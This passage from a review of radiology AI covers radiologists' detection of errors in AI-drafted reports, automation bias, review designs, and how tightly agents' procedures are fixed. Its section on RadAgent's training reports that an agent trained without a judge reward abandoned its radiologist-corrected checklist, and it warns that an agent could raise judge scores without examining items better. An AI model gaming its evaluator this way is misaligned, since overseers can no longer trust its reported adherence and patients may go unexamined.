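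| Errors planted in a version | Number of versions | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 84 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 100 | 4.2 |

The model planted 1,072 errors and two people read each version, which gave 2,144 chances to find one. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, or 74% of that number. This figure may differ from the true detection rate because the published totals do not match each logged error to a planted one. False alarms probably added little, since the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of the clean versions. Logging the same planted error twice, once in the findings and once in the impression, would also raise the figure.

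Even with the correct answer available, experienced radiologists logged about a quarter fewer errors than the model had inserted. They may have considered some discrepancies too minor to write down. The researchers had intended every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as likely to change a patient's treatment or follow-up. They considered 71% of the invented findings insignificant, often because the finding was benign.

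The radiologists also agreed less on how many errors in a report were significant (Kendall's tau between pairs of readers was 0.40) than on how many errors it contained in total (0.69). This is a problem for any study that relies on one expert to decide which remaining errors are significant, as the experiment by Acosta and colleagues did.

### Proofreading a report without the scan

Other experiments asked readers to find errors in a single text, without a reference report. In the earliest, from 2024, Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, wrong insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior ones 80.0%.

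Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used head CT reports from a public US database in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*. Human readers found between 33% and 69% of the factual errors and took 82 to 121 seconds per report. According to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, a trade summary, the readers included neurologists as well as radiologists, and factual errors were mistakes such as a wrong location or measurement. The readers did better on errors of interpretation, finding roughly the same share as GPT-4, which found 84%.

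*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) cites this experiment but attributes the model's result to Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4. In its own experiment, 12 radiologists at different career stages received 100 Chinese emergency reports. Half of the reports contained planted errors, 64 in total. Eighteen errors mixed up left and right, and 14 were spelling mistakes. The rest included wrong units and abnormalities that were described in the findings but missing from the impression.

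Two other studies used errors from real reports instead of planted ones. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists read 300 reports that contained 335 errors confirmed by experts. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* compared radiologists with people outside the specialty.

| Reports | Errors | Readers | Share found |
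|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mixed reports (2024) | Planted | Senior radiologists | 89% |
| | | Attendings and residents | 80% |
| Head CT | Planted, factual only | Radiologists and neurologists | 33–69% |
| 100 emergency reports | 64 planted | Senior radiologists | 72–94% |
| | | Attending radiologists | 66–70% |
| | | Residents | 36–53% |
| 300 X-ray, CT and MRI reports | 335 real | Three radiologists | 67%, 53% and 45% |
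| Chinese reports | Real | Senior radiologists | 78% |
| | | Junior radiologists | 80% |

Part of the spread comes from scoring. For the 335 real errors, readers received credit only if they assigned the error to the right category, even if they had noticed the mistake. Experience helped a great deal with the emergency reports but not at all in the last study, so seniority alone does not predict how well a radiologist will proofread.

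In the last study, non-radiologists found 66% of the errors and non-physicians found 38%, so much of this work needs no training in radiology. For example, a layperson can see that the findings mention the left finger and the impression mentions the right one.

Two groups of six radiologists read the emergency reports, and the second group did better at every level of seniority. Its condition was modelled on a test in which a language model was first given six example reports. Of the 18 errors that confused left and right, the two residents in the first group found 7 and 5, while the two in the second found 15 and 14. Examples of what to look for may have helped, but the groups were different people, and two residents per group are too few to tell.

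### Acceptable drafts and correct drafts

Many studies of drafted reports measure whether radiologists find a draft acceptable rather than how many errors it contains. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They identified missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

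The AI reports came close to the human ones, but the raters also rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports. Of the radiologists' reports, 17.8% had a missed finding, 9.7% had a false finding and 73.3% were accepted, which adds up to about 100%. This suggests that raters generally accepted a report when they noticed nothing wrong. A high acceptance rate, like a low edit rate, can therefore come from an inattentive reader.

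Acceptability can rise because radiologists miss more errors. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an important error. A radiologist who notices half of the errors approves 90 drafts, while a tired one who notices only a quarter approves 95.

Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays. Acceptability, the share of drafts that radiologists approved without revision, rose during the study. The researchers interpreted the rise as growing confidence in the AI, but the radiologists may also have learned which edits were unnecessary or started to check less.

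Raters can also prefer a draft that contains a mistake if the report they compare it with contains a more serious one. The systematic review describes another chest X-ray study in which at least half the raters considered the AI report as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Both the AI and the clinician reports contained clinically significant errors.

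Comparing the radiologist's final answer with an independent reference is more informative. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. With real AI drafts, they spent 14 seconds less per image and became more sensitive to certain findings.

An average gain in sensitivity can hide harm from wrong drafts. If a draft is right on 90 images and wrong on 10, the radiologist may pick up several extra findings from the 90 and accept several mistakes from the 10, and average sensitivity can still rise. To learn whether radiologists catch errors, researchers would have to report the results for the wrong drafts separately.

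### Error-hunting, checking and signing

These studies set their readers quite different tasks:

| Task | What the reader has | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a draft with a correct report | Two texts | Errors logged, about 74% of the number planted |
| Proofreading | One text | Share of errors found, from 33% to 94% |
| Checking a draft in an experiment | A draft and the images | Speed, accuracy and errors in the final reports |
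| Signing reports in routine care | A draft, the images and other patients waiting | Speed, peer ratings and later corrections |

Readers in the proofreading experiments, like the doctors in the message experiment, encountered far more errors than they would at work. Half of the reports in the emergency experiment contained an error. A radiologist signing routine reports also has to interpret the scan and answer the referring doctor's question. Detection should therefore be lower in routine work than in the proofreading experiments.

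Access to the images, by contrast, can help radiologists catch errors. If a draft invents a rib fracture and repeats it in the impression, the text is consistent, so a proofreader can't detect the error, but a radiologist can look at the rib. The proofreading results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how well radiologists catch errors when they have the scan.

Experiments can also make readers unusually sceptical of AI. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* discusses a chest X-ray study in which six readers reported low trust in the AI. It warns that radiologists may override even correct suggestions when researchers present them as experimental. The same radiologists might defer more to a product their hospital has bought.

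Radiologists would probably have more errors to catch in reports drafted by CT models than in the drafts Acosta and colleagues used in their experiment, which GPT-4 built from radiologists' own findings. Corbière and colleagues used their scoring software to compare reports from 13 CT models with a template that gave every patient the same normal report. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the number of important errors was significantly higher in the model's reports than in the template. The exact counts are uncertain because the software tends to overrate the importance of errors and treats the original report as correct.

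Some errors appear to reflect what the model usually writes rather than what the image shows. CT-Chat, which writes RadAgent's first draft, reported atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the scans where the original report mentioned it and in 49% of those where it did not. Another model, Merlin, reported a previous hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the original report described a prostate. Any radiologist would delete the hysterectomy, but atelectasis is common and often slight, so a radiologist could easily leave a false mention of it in the report.

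Myronenko and colleagues' model did best on CT-RATE, with 1.67 important errors per report against 2.11 for the template. Of those 1.67 errors, 0.38 were unsupported claims and 1.29 were findings from the original report that the draft omitted or contradicted. A radiologist who edits such a draft therefore has to supply, on average, more than one important finding per patient from the scan itself, a step the proofreading experiments don't include. Corbière and colleagues say the next step is a reader study of how much time such drafts save.

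## Why reviewers accept wrong drafts, and ways of arranging review

Lack of knowledge explains only some of the errors that reviewers let through. Family doctors know the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, yet in the patient-message experiment only 5 of 20 flagged the draft that failed to address them. Research on pilots and other operators of automated systems describes several ways people accept mistakes they could have recognised, and each needs a different remedy.

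### Automation bias, anchoring, inattention and justified trust

*Michael is better than Mehmet* reprints a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe automation bias as using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of carefully looking for and weighing the evidence. A commission error is following output that is wrong. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out. In this literature, "omission" therefore means a human lapse, not a gap in a draft, although such a gap can cause the lapse.

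Suppose a model drafts the checklist item "recommend follow-up for solid nodules of 8 mm or more", but the hospital's guideline sets the threshold at 6 mm. A radiologist writing this item would look up the number in the guideline, but the radiologist reviewing the draft sees a number already there and approves the item without checking. This is automation bias, and here it causes a commission error.

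Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. An anchored radiologist does think about the limit, but starts from 8 mm and asks whether it is defensible. The figure sounds familiar and larger nodules are more often cancerous, so the radiologist accepts it. The same person might have remembered 6 mm if the line had been blank. A colleague's handwritten list could have the same effect.

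Reviewers become less attentive when errors are rare. After 200 correct items, the radiologist reads the next one without checking its number against anything, and misses an error they might have caught at the start of the session.

A radiologist can also have a good reason to accept the item. If an audit has found that 99 in 100 of the tool's limits are correct, and the radiologist's own memory is less reliable, accepting the tool's number will usually be right. Whether to look it up anyway depends on what is at stake. If the number will apply to thousands of scans, it is worth taking two minutes to check it against the guideline.

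All four lead to the same wrong checklist, but an experiment can tell them apart:

| Cause | What the radiologist does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Skips the guideline | Reviewers look up less when they have a machine's draft |
| Anchoring | Judges the limit starting from 8 mm | Answers move towards the draft's number, whoever wrote it |
| Inattention | Reads without comparing | Detection improves when errors are more frequent |
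| Justified trust | Relies on the tool's record | Acceptance falls when the tool's record is poor |

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated good from bad reliance with two rates. Both require the physician to answer before seeing the advice:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the right advice) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

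relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

The 46 physicians in this study, who answered questions about skin disease, accepted 64.3% of the system's helpful corrections and kept 64.6% of their right answers when the system contradicted them. Someone who always deferred to the system would score 100% and 0% on these two measures, and someone who ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians could therefore partly tell good advice from bad.

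Reliable tools make inattention more likely. In research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people monitoring a less reliable system detected more of its failures, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists other conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch errors, such as when they are doing several tasks at once or reaching the end of a shift. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people also become worse at spotting rare and unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. This decline can occur over a day of reviewing drafted reports, though not over a single nine-item checklist.

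However, less attentive review can still leave fewer errors in use if the drafts are better. In the earlier nine-item example, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors left 4% of items wrong. If a better model gets 2% of items wrong and a less alert reviewer catches 30% of those errors, 1.4% of items remain wrong, even though the review contributes much less than before.

### Experiments with wrong advice

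The mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 predates current drafting tools but shows how large the effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

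| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so part of each drop may come from lacking the help of a right suggestion rather than from being harmed by a wrong one.

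Experiments that also test readers without AI can isolate the harm from its errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable 19 times in 30 without AI but only 7 times in 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in 30 both ways, but the study had too few readers to show that experience always protects against this effect.

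Software can also mislead people by failing to warn them of an error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed for invented patients. When the software failed to warn them of a prescribing error, their omission errors in simple scenarios rose by 33.3% compared with having no warning software. Correct warnings cut omission errors by 38.3%.

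The effect also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

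Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the altered set did not lower scores on the three cases without errors, it lowered them by about 28 points on the other three. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without the tool, so the trial can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the lost benefit of correct advice. Twenty hours of training were not enough to protect physicians, and because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped at all.

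### How the form of an explanation matters

A drafting tool can give a recommendation with or without reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and CT or MRI images, making 2,020 assessments in total. One group had no help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format.

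| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no help | Radiologists' agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first entry) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. A list of diagnoses may have the opposite effect because it invites the reader to choose one of them, even if the right diagnosis is missing.

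But the format also changed GPT-4's answers, so the groups received advice of different quality. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which support could make the most difference. A regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

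The figures for following wrong advice are less reliable. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and on seven with the list, so the figures come from small and partly different sets of cases. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake without the model also counts as having followed it. A checklist draft could easily include a reason for every item, but this experiment is only modest evidence that doing so would help reviewers catch more errors.

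### How assisted clinicians can do better on average

A hospital might reply that clinicians usually do better with AI than without it, and the evidence largely supports this. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians assisted by language models did better on average on several measures of diagnosis, though results varied widely and publication bias was a substantial risk. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of simulated consultations without assistance and 75% with it.

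This is compatible with the experiments on wrong advice, because the average depends on how often the advice is wrong:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

Suppose right advice raises a physician's accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 25. If 90% of the advice is right, accuracy rises by 11 points (0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 25). If half is wrong, as in the altered arm of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, accuracy falls by 5 points, even though the physician responds to right and wrong advice the same way as before. With these figures, the tool improves accuracy overall only if more than 62.5% of its advice is right.

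*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a trial in which AI assistance both corrected and introduced diagnostic errors. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings and a right one to a wrong one in 32, a net gain of 8.5 percentage points. But in 12 of those 32 they clearly adopted the model's error, which is a tenth of the readings in which the model was wrong.

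An average over thousands of readings is less reassuring for reusable material, because a single accepted error recurs in case after case.

Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed most of them at reading chest X-rays, yet they gained nothing on average from its help because they gave its output too little weight. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,250 treatment plans by 250 physicians, scoring each from 0 to 100 for how many of an expert panel's requirements it met. Plans written with AI support scored 12.9 points higher than unaided ones, and the system's own plans scored 19.1 points higher than the AI-supported ones. Making reviewers more suspicious, without any other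 change, could therefore do more harm by leading them to reject good advice than it prevents by helping them catch errors.

### Forming a view before reading the AI's

One way to weaken anchoring is to have the clinician answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US physicians who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group could use a customised GPT-4 system from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google or medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

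Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they added the AI as a second opinion and 85% when they used the AI first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial could detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. Answering before seeing the AI's output gave physicians no advantage here and may have hurt their performance, perhaps because the AI alone scored higher than the physicians and those who saw it first used more of its output.

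The result does not show whether answering first protects against wrong drafts, because Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. The main drawback was that answering first added an average of 57 seconds to a case of about ten and a half minutes, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions.

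The trial also found anchoring in the other direction, with the AI influenced by the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent answer 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The model tended to repeat the physician's view despite instructions to disregard it. To provide a real second opinion, the AI has to generate its answer without the physician's in the prompt.

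### Withholding or flagging doubtful output

Software can also hide the output most likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for slightly altered cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination, and the AI gave a score for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the software withheld the AI's wrong scores and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the software would withhold.

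| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores ended the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Before starting, clinicians had to acknowledge that a withheld score did not mean the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have interpreted it that way, or may have thought more readily of the conditions whose scores they could see. In an exploratory comparison, undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had.

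Even this partial recovery may be optimistic. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and included about 11% correct scores among those hidden to imitate an imperfect filter. A working system has to predict which of its outputs are wrong. A drafting model that leaves out a doubtful checklist item could mislead a reviewer in the same way, since the reviewer may not notice the omission. It would be safer to print the heading, such as "nodule size limit", with a blank for the reviewer to complete.

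The alternative is to show the doubtful output with a warning. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In it, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be small, and because both cues appeared together, the trial can't show which one helped.

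### Links from each claim to its source

Many drafting tools now link statements to a source so that the reviewer can check them. Chanda and colleagues studied how 46 physicians used such links. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

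| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians usually gave up their own correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but almost always resisted the wrong answer when no passage did. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to establish the answer. In the checklist example, the link might lead to a paragraph on nodules that mentions 8 mm as the limit for a different step, and a radiologist who sees "8 mm" there could become more confident in the mistaken limit.

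The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already begun to doubt themselves. No group saw the answers without citations. The study therefore shows only that a link is not a substitute for reading the part of the source about the exact claim, not that links do more harm than good.

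### Writing one's own list first

These trials all concerned single cases. None had clinicians correct a checklist or protocol for repeated use, so applying the results to reusable material is an extrapolation. The trial by Everett and colleagues came closest to testing the practice of writing a list before seeing the draft. Its physicians wrote down three diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and up to three next steps before consulting the AI.

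For a checklist, the radiologist would write a list from the guideline and experience, while the model drafts another without access to the radiologist's list. Someone then marks every difference, and the radiologist settles each one against the guideline. If the radiologist wrote 6 mm and the draft has 8 mm, the radiologist has to check the guideline. If the draft omits the spine and the radiologist's list includes it, the comparison exposes an omission that the radiologist might never notice by rereading the draft. The method cannot reveal an item that both lists omit, and a radiologist attached to their own list may reject good suggestions from the draft.

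This arrangement is much easier to justify for checklists than for single cases because it takes far less time. Answering first added 57 to 92 seconds per case in the trial, which would come to roughly 160 to 260 hours over 10,000 patients. A nine-item checklist for the same 10,000 patients would be written only once, which might take an hour.

A direct trial would be fairly small. Researchers could plant six errors and omissions in a drafted checklist, have half of the reviewers write their own list first, and count how many of the six each group misses. To tell a detection rate of 70% from one of 50%, each group would need about 90 chances to catch an error, or 15 reviewers with six chances each. In practice, each group would need somewhat more reviewers, because careful reviewers tend to catch more of the errors than careless ones.

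## How much of an agent's procedure to fix in advance

Before an agent starts, a clinician can correct only the parts of its procedure that are written down. RadAgent's nine-item checklist takes perhaps an hour to review, but the agent chooses its tools, questions and stopping point for each patient, so nobody can correct those choices in advance. If a hospital instead wrote out every question and size limit, the reviewer would have much more to check, but the agent would have fewer chances to go wrong, as long as the instructions suited the patient.

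Pre-specification is the part of an agent's procedure that people fix before the agent sees a case. Adherence is how much of that part the agent carries out. Limits on permitted actions are restrictions that the surrounding software enforces. For example, a checklist instruction to check the bones is pre-specification, and whether the agent then queries any tool about the bones is a matter of adherence. If the software gives the agent no way to send a report to the referring doctor, that is a limit on its actions, and it holds even if the agent ignores the checklist.

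### Designs from set questions to no plan

*CT-Agent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fixes nearly every step of drafting a chest CT report. The system has ten tools, each trained for one region: lungs, airways, mediastinum, heart, oesophagus, pleura, bones, thyroid, breasts and abdomen. It sends the scan to all ten in parallel, and each answers a question from a prepared pool. The system then combines the answers into a report, using similar past reports as models for the wording. Because the tools run in parallel, a finding in the lungs cannot prompt a second look at the bones. No tool is trained for medical devices, which have their own item on RadAgent's list, so a pacemaker appears in the report only if an answer about one of the ten regions happens to mention it.

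*Vision-language model for report generation and outcome prediction in CT pulmonary angiogram* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for contrast-enhanced scans used to look for blood clots in the lung arteries. Roschewitz and colleagues call it CTPA-Agent and describe a fixed sequence of steps. A classifier checks for 32 abnormalities related to clots, a vision-language model answers predefined questions about each region, and another model rewrites the answers as a report. A reviewer can check whether the list of 32 abnormalities leaves any out.

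*MedAgent-Pro* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fixes the plan for each disease in advance. The software retrieves the five most relevant passages from a library built from MedlinePlus, a US government health information site, and a vision-language model turns them into a list of signs to assess and steps for assessing them. For glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, one step outlines the optic disc at the back of the eye and the hollow "cup" within it, and a later step calculates the ratio of their sizes. The software stores the steps in a file, along with the tool for each. For each patient, the model only selects the steps for which data exist, so it skips the visual field step if the patient hasn't had that test.

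A doctor could read and correct such a file before use. In the published workflow, though, the model fixes the plan in advance and no clinician reviews it before it is used. Clinicians in the study rated the finished diagnoses.

*Radiologist Copilot*, by Yu, Huang and colleagues (2025), leaves more of the procedure to the model. The system drafts the liver section of CT reports, and its planner chooses each tool after seeing the result of the previous one, for at most ten steps. But it examines a preset list of topics, which the researchers derived by grouping past reports: the liver's surface, tissue, bile ducts and any lesions.

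RadAgent always starts with a draft from CT-Chat, and its checklist covers the same nine topics each time. The agent writes its own plan for each scan and may revise that plan along the way.

The least constrained agents receive tools and a request but no plan. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier medical agents of this kind for tending to answer diagnostic questions from their own model without selecting suitable tools. One of them, MMedAgent, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 52.4% for glaucoma, where guessing gives 50%. MedAgent-Pro reached 90.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4o, though it also had better measuring tools for the task.

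| System | Fixed before the case | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| CT-Agent | Regions, tools and a pool of questions | Wording of the report |
| CTPA-Agent | 32 abnormalities, then set questions | Wording of the report |
| MedAgent-Pro | Steps and tools for each disease | Which steps the data allow, and how reliable each result is |
| Radiologist Copilot | Topics, report templates, ten-step limit | Next tool, choice of template |
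| RadAgent | First step and nine topics | Tools, questions, order and stopping point |
| Agent without a plan | Tools only | Everything else |

Some newer systems don't fit neatly on this scale. In *CT-Navigator* (2026), a general-purpose model explores a scan in stages and calls radiology tools. It correctly answered 79.5% of the 7,000 questions in the project's own test. But a question about the kidneys already identifies the organ to examine, so the score doesn't show whether an agent writing a whole report would examine every organ.

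### How RadAgent learned to follow its checklist

RadAgent had the checklist in its instructions throughout training. For each training scan, it made eight attempts at a report, and each attempt received its own reward. During the first 90 of the 150 steps, the reward was

early reward = quality + 0.5 × diversity + 0.5 × coherence + 0.1 × success

and afterwards it was

late reward = quality + 0.2 × diversity + 0.2 × coherence + 0.1 × success + 0.2 × (adherence / 5 + sequence / 5)

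Quality is the sum of two F1 scores, one for the 18 standard abnormalities and one for all abnormal findings, so it runs from 0 to 2. Diversity is the share of the ten tools that the agent used at least once. Coherence is the share of tool calls whose output went into a later call or provided text for the report, and success is the share of calls that ran without failing. A separate language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the agent followed the checklist and how sensible and concise its sequence of calls was.

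In the early phase, trying one more tool earned 0.05, and covering the checklist earned nothing directly. In the late phase, trying one more tool earned 0.02, and each extra point for adherence earned 0.04. Going from the worst adherence score to the best earned 0.16, as much as raising both F1 scores by 8 points.

Roschewitz and colleagues also trained two other versions to test this schedule:

| When the judge's scores counted | Result |
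|---|---|
| After step 90 | The version they chose, for its balance of report quality and adherence |
| Never | The agent stopped respecting the checklist and made less coherent tool calls |
| From the start | Report quality suffered, because the judge penalised early exploration |

In the version without the judge, the agent no longer followed the checklist after training, even though a radiologist had corrected it and the agent received it with every scan. This is probably because both quality scores count only abnormal findings, so the agent earned no reward for checking normal bones. Correcting a checklist therefore protects patients only if somebody also measures whether the agent follows it.

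The comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding adherence. The judge's two scores were always added to the reward together, and the version that started with them also started with the lower weights for diversity and coherence. Any of these changes could have hurt report quality. The researchers also measured adherence with the same kind of judge score that the agent had trained on, and they don't report checking those scores against a radiologist's. An agent can learn to raise a judge's scores without examining the items any better, for instance by naming each one in a question.

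The researchers kept the list short and coarse to let the agent refine its own procedure. These results also qualify that reasoning, because the agent used some of that freedom to abandon the list, and the researchers had to add a reward to keep it on the nine topics. The agent could still choose how to investigate each topic.

### The case for fixing the procedure tightly

The argument for tight specification is that people can review a fixed procedure once, test it before use and audit it afterwards. All three are harder when an agent makes choices case by case.

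Review is worth more when the document covers more of the procedure, because more of the corrections carry over to later patients. But a more detailed document is also more likely to contain an error. If each item has a 4% chance of being wrong after review, as in the earlier nine-item example, a 60-item protocol has a 91% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96⁶⁰). Each error would probably affect fewer patients, since a narrow item applies less often, but the reviewer would need far longer to find the errors.

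Testing is easier when the agent does the same thing every time. An agent that can take nine items in any order, with any of three tools for each, has 9! × 3⁹ possible routes, or about 7.1 billion, which is too many to test. A fixed procedure has only one route, so if it fails on five of 100 past scans, staff can rerun those five and find the step that went wrong.

A hospital can estimate an agent's error rate without testing every route, though, by running it on a random sample of scans and counting the wrong reports. Fixed steps also don't guarantee consistent results. CT-Agent's questions come from a set pool, but a language model answers them, so changing the model can change the answers. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) had to keep old models running because newer ones broke its agent's workflow.

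When the procedure is fixed, an auditor can compare the record of a run with it and see at once that a step is missing. When the agent chooses its own steps, the auditor first has to decide whether it should have examined the spine in that particular patient. But a completed step may still have been done poorly. An auditor who checked only that each step was done would accept RadAgent's vague sentence on medical devices.

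There is some evidence that plans also improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues added the parts of MedAgent-Pro one at a time and measured balanced accuracy:

| Version | Glaucoma | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| With a plan | 75.9% | 63.3% |
| With a plan and measuring tools | 88.5% | 73.4% |
| With reliability checks as well | 90.4% | 77.8% |

The plan alone added 19.5 points for glaucoma and 6.5 for heart disease. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues removed the preset analysis of liver structures, their system's GREEN score fell from 0.44 to 0.23. Both experiments compared having a plan with having none. Neither tested a fixed plan against one that the agent writes for the patient and revises, so they are stronger evidence for planning than for fixing the plan in advance.

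In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that combining the signs into a diagnosis using explicit weights worked better than giving the model all the signs and letting it judge freely. When left to judge freely, the model often focused on only some of the signs.

### The case for leaving the agent room

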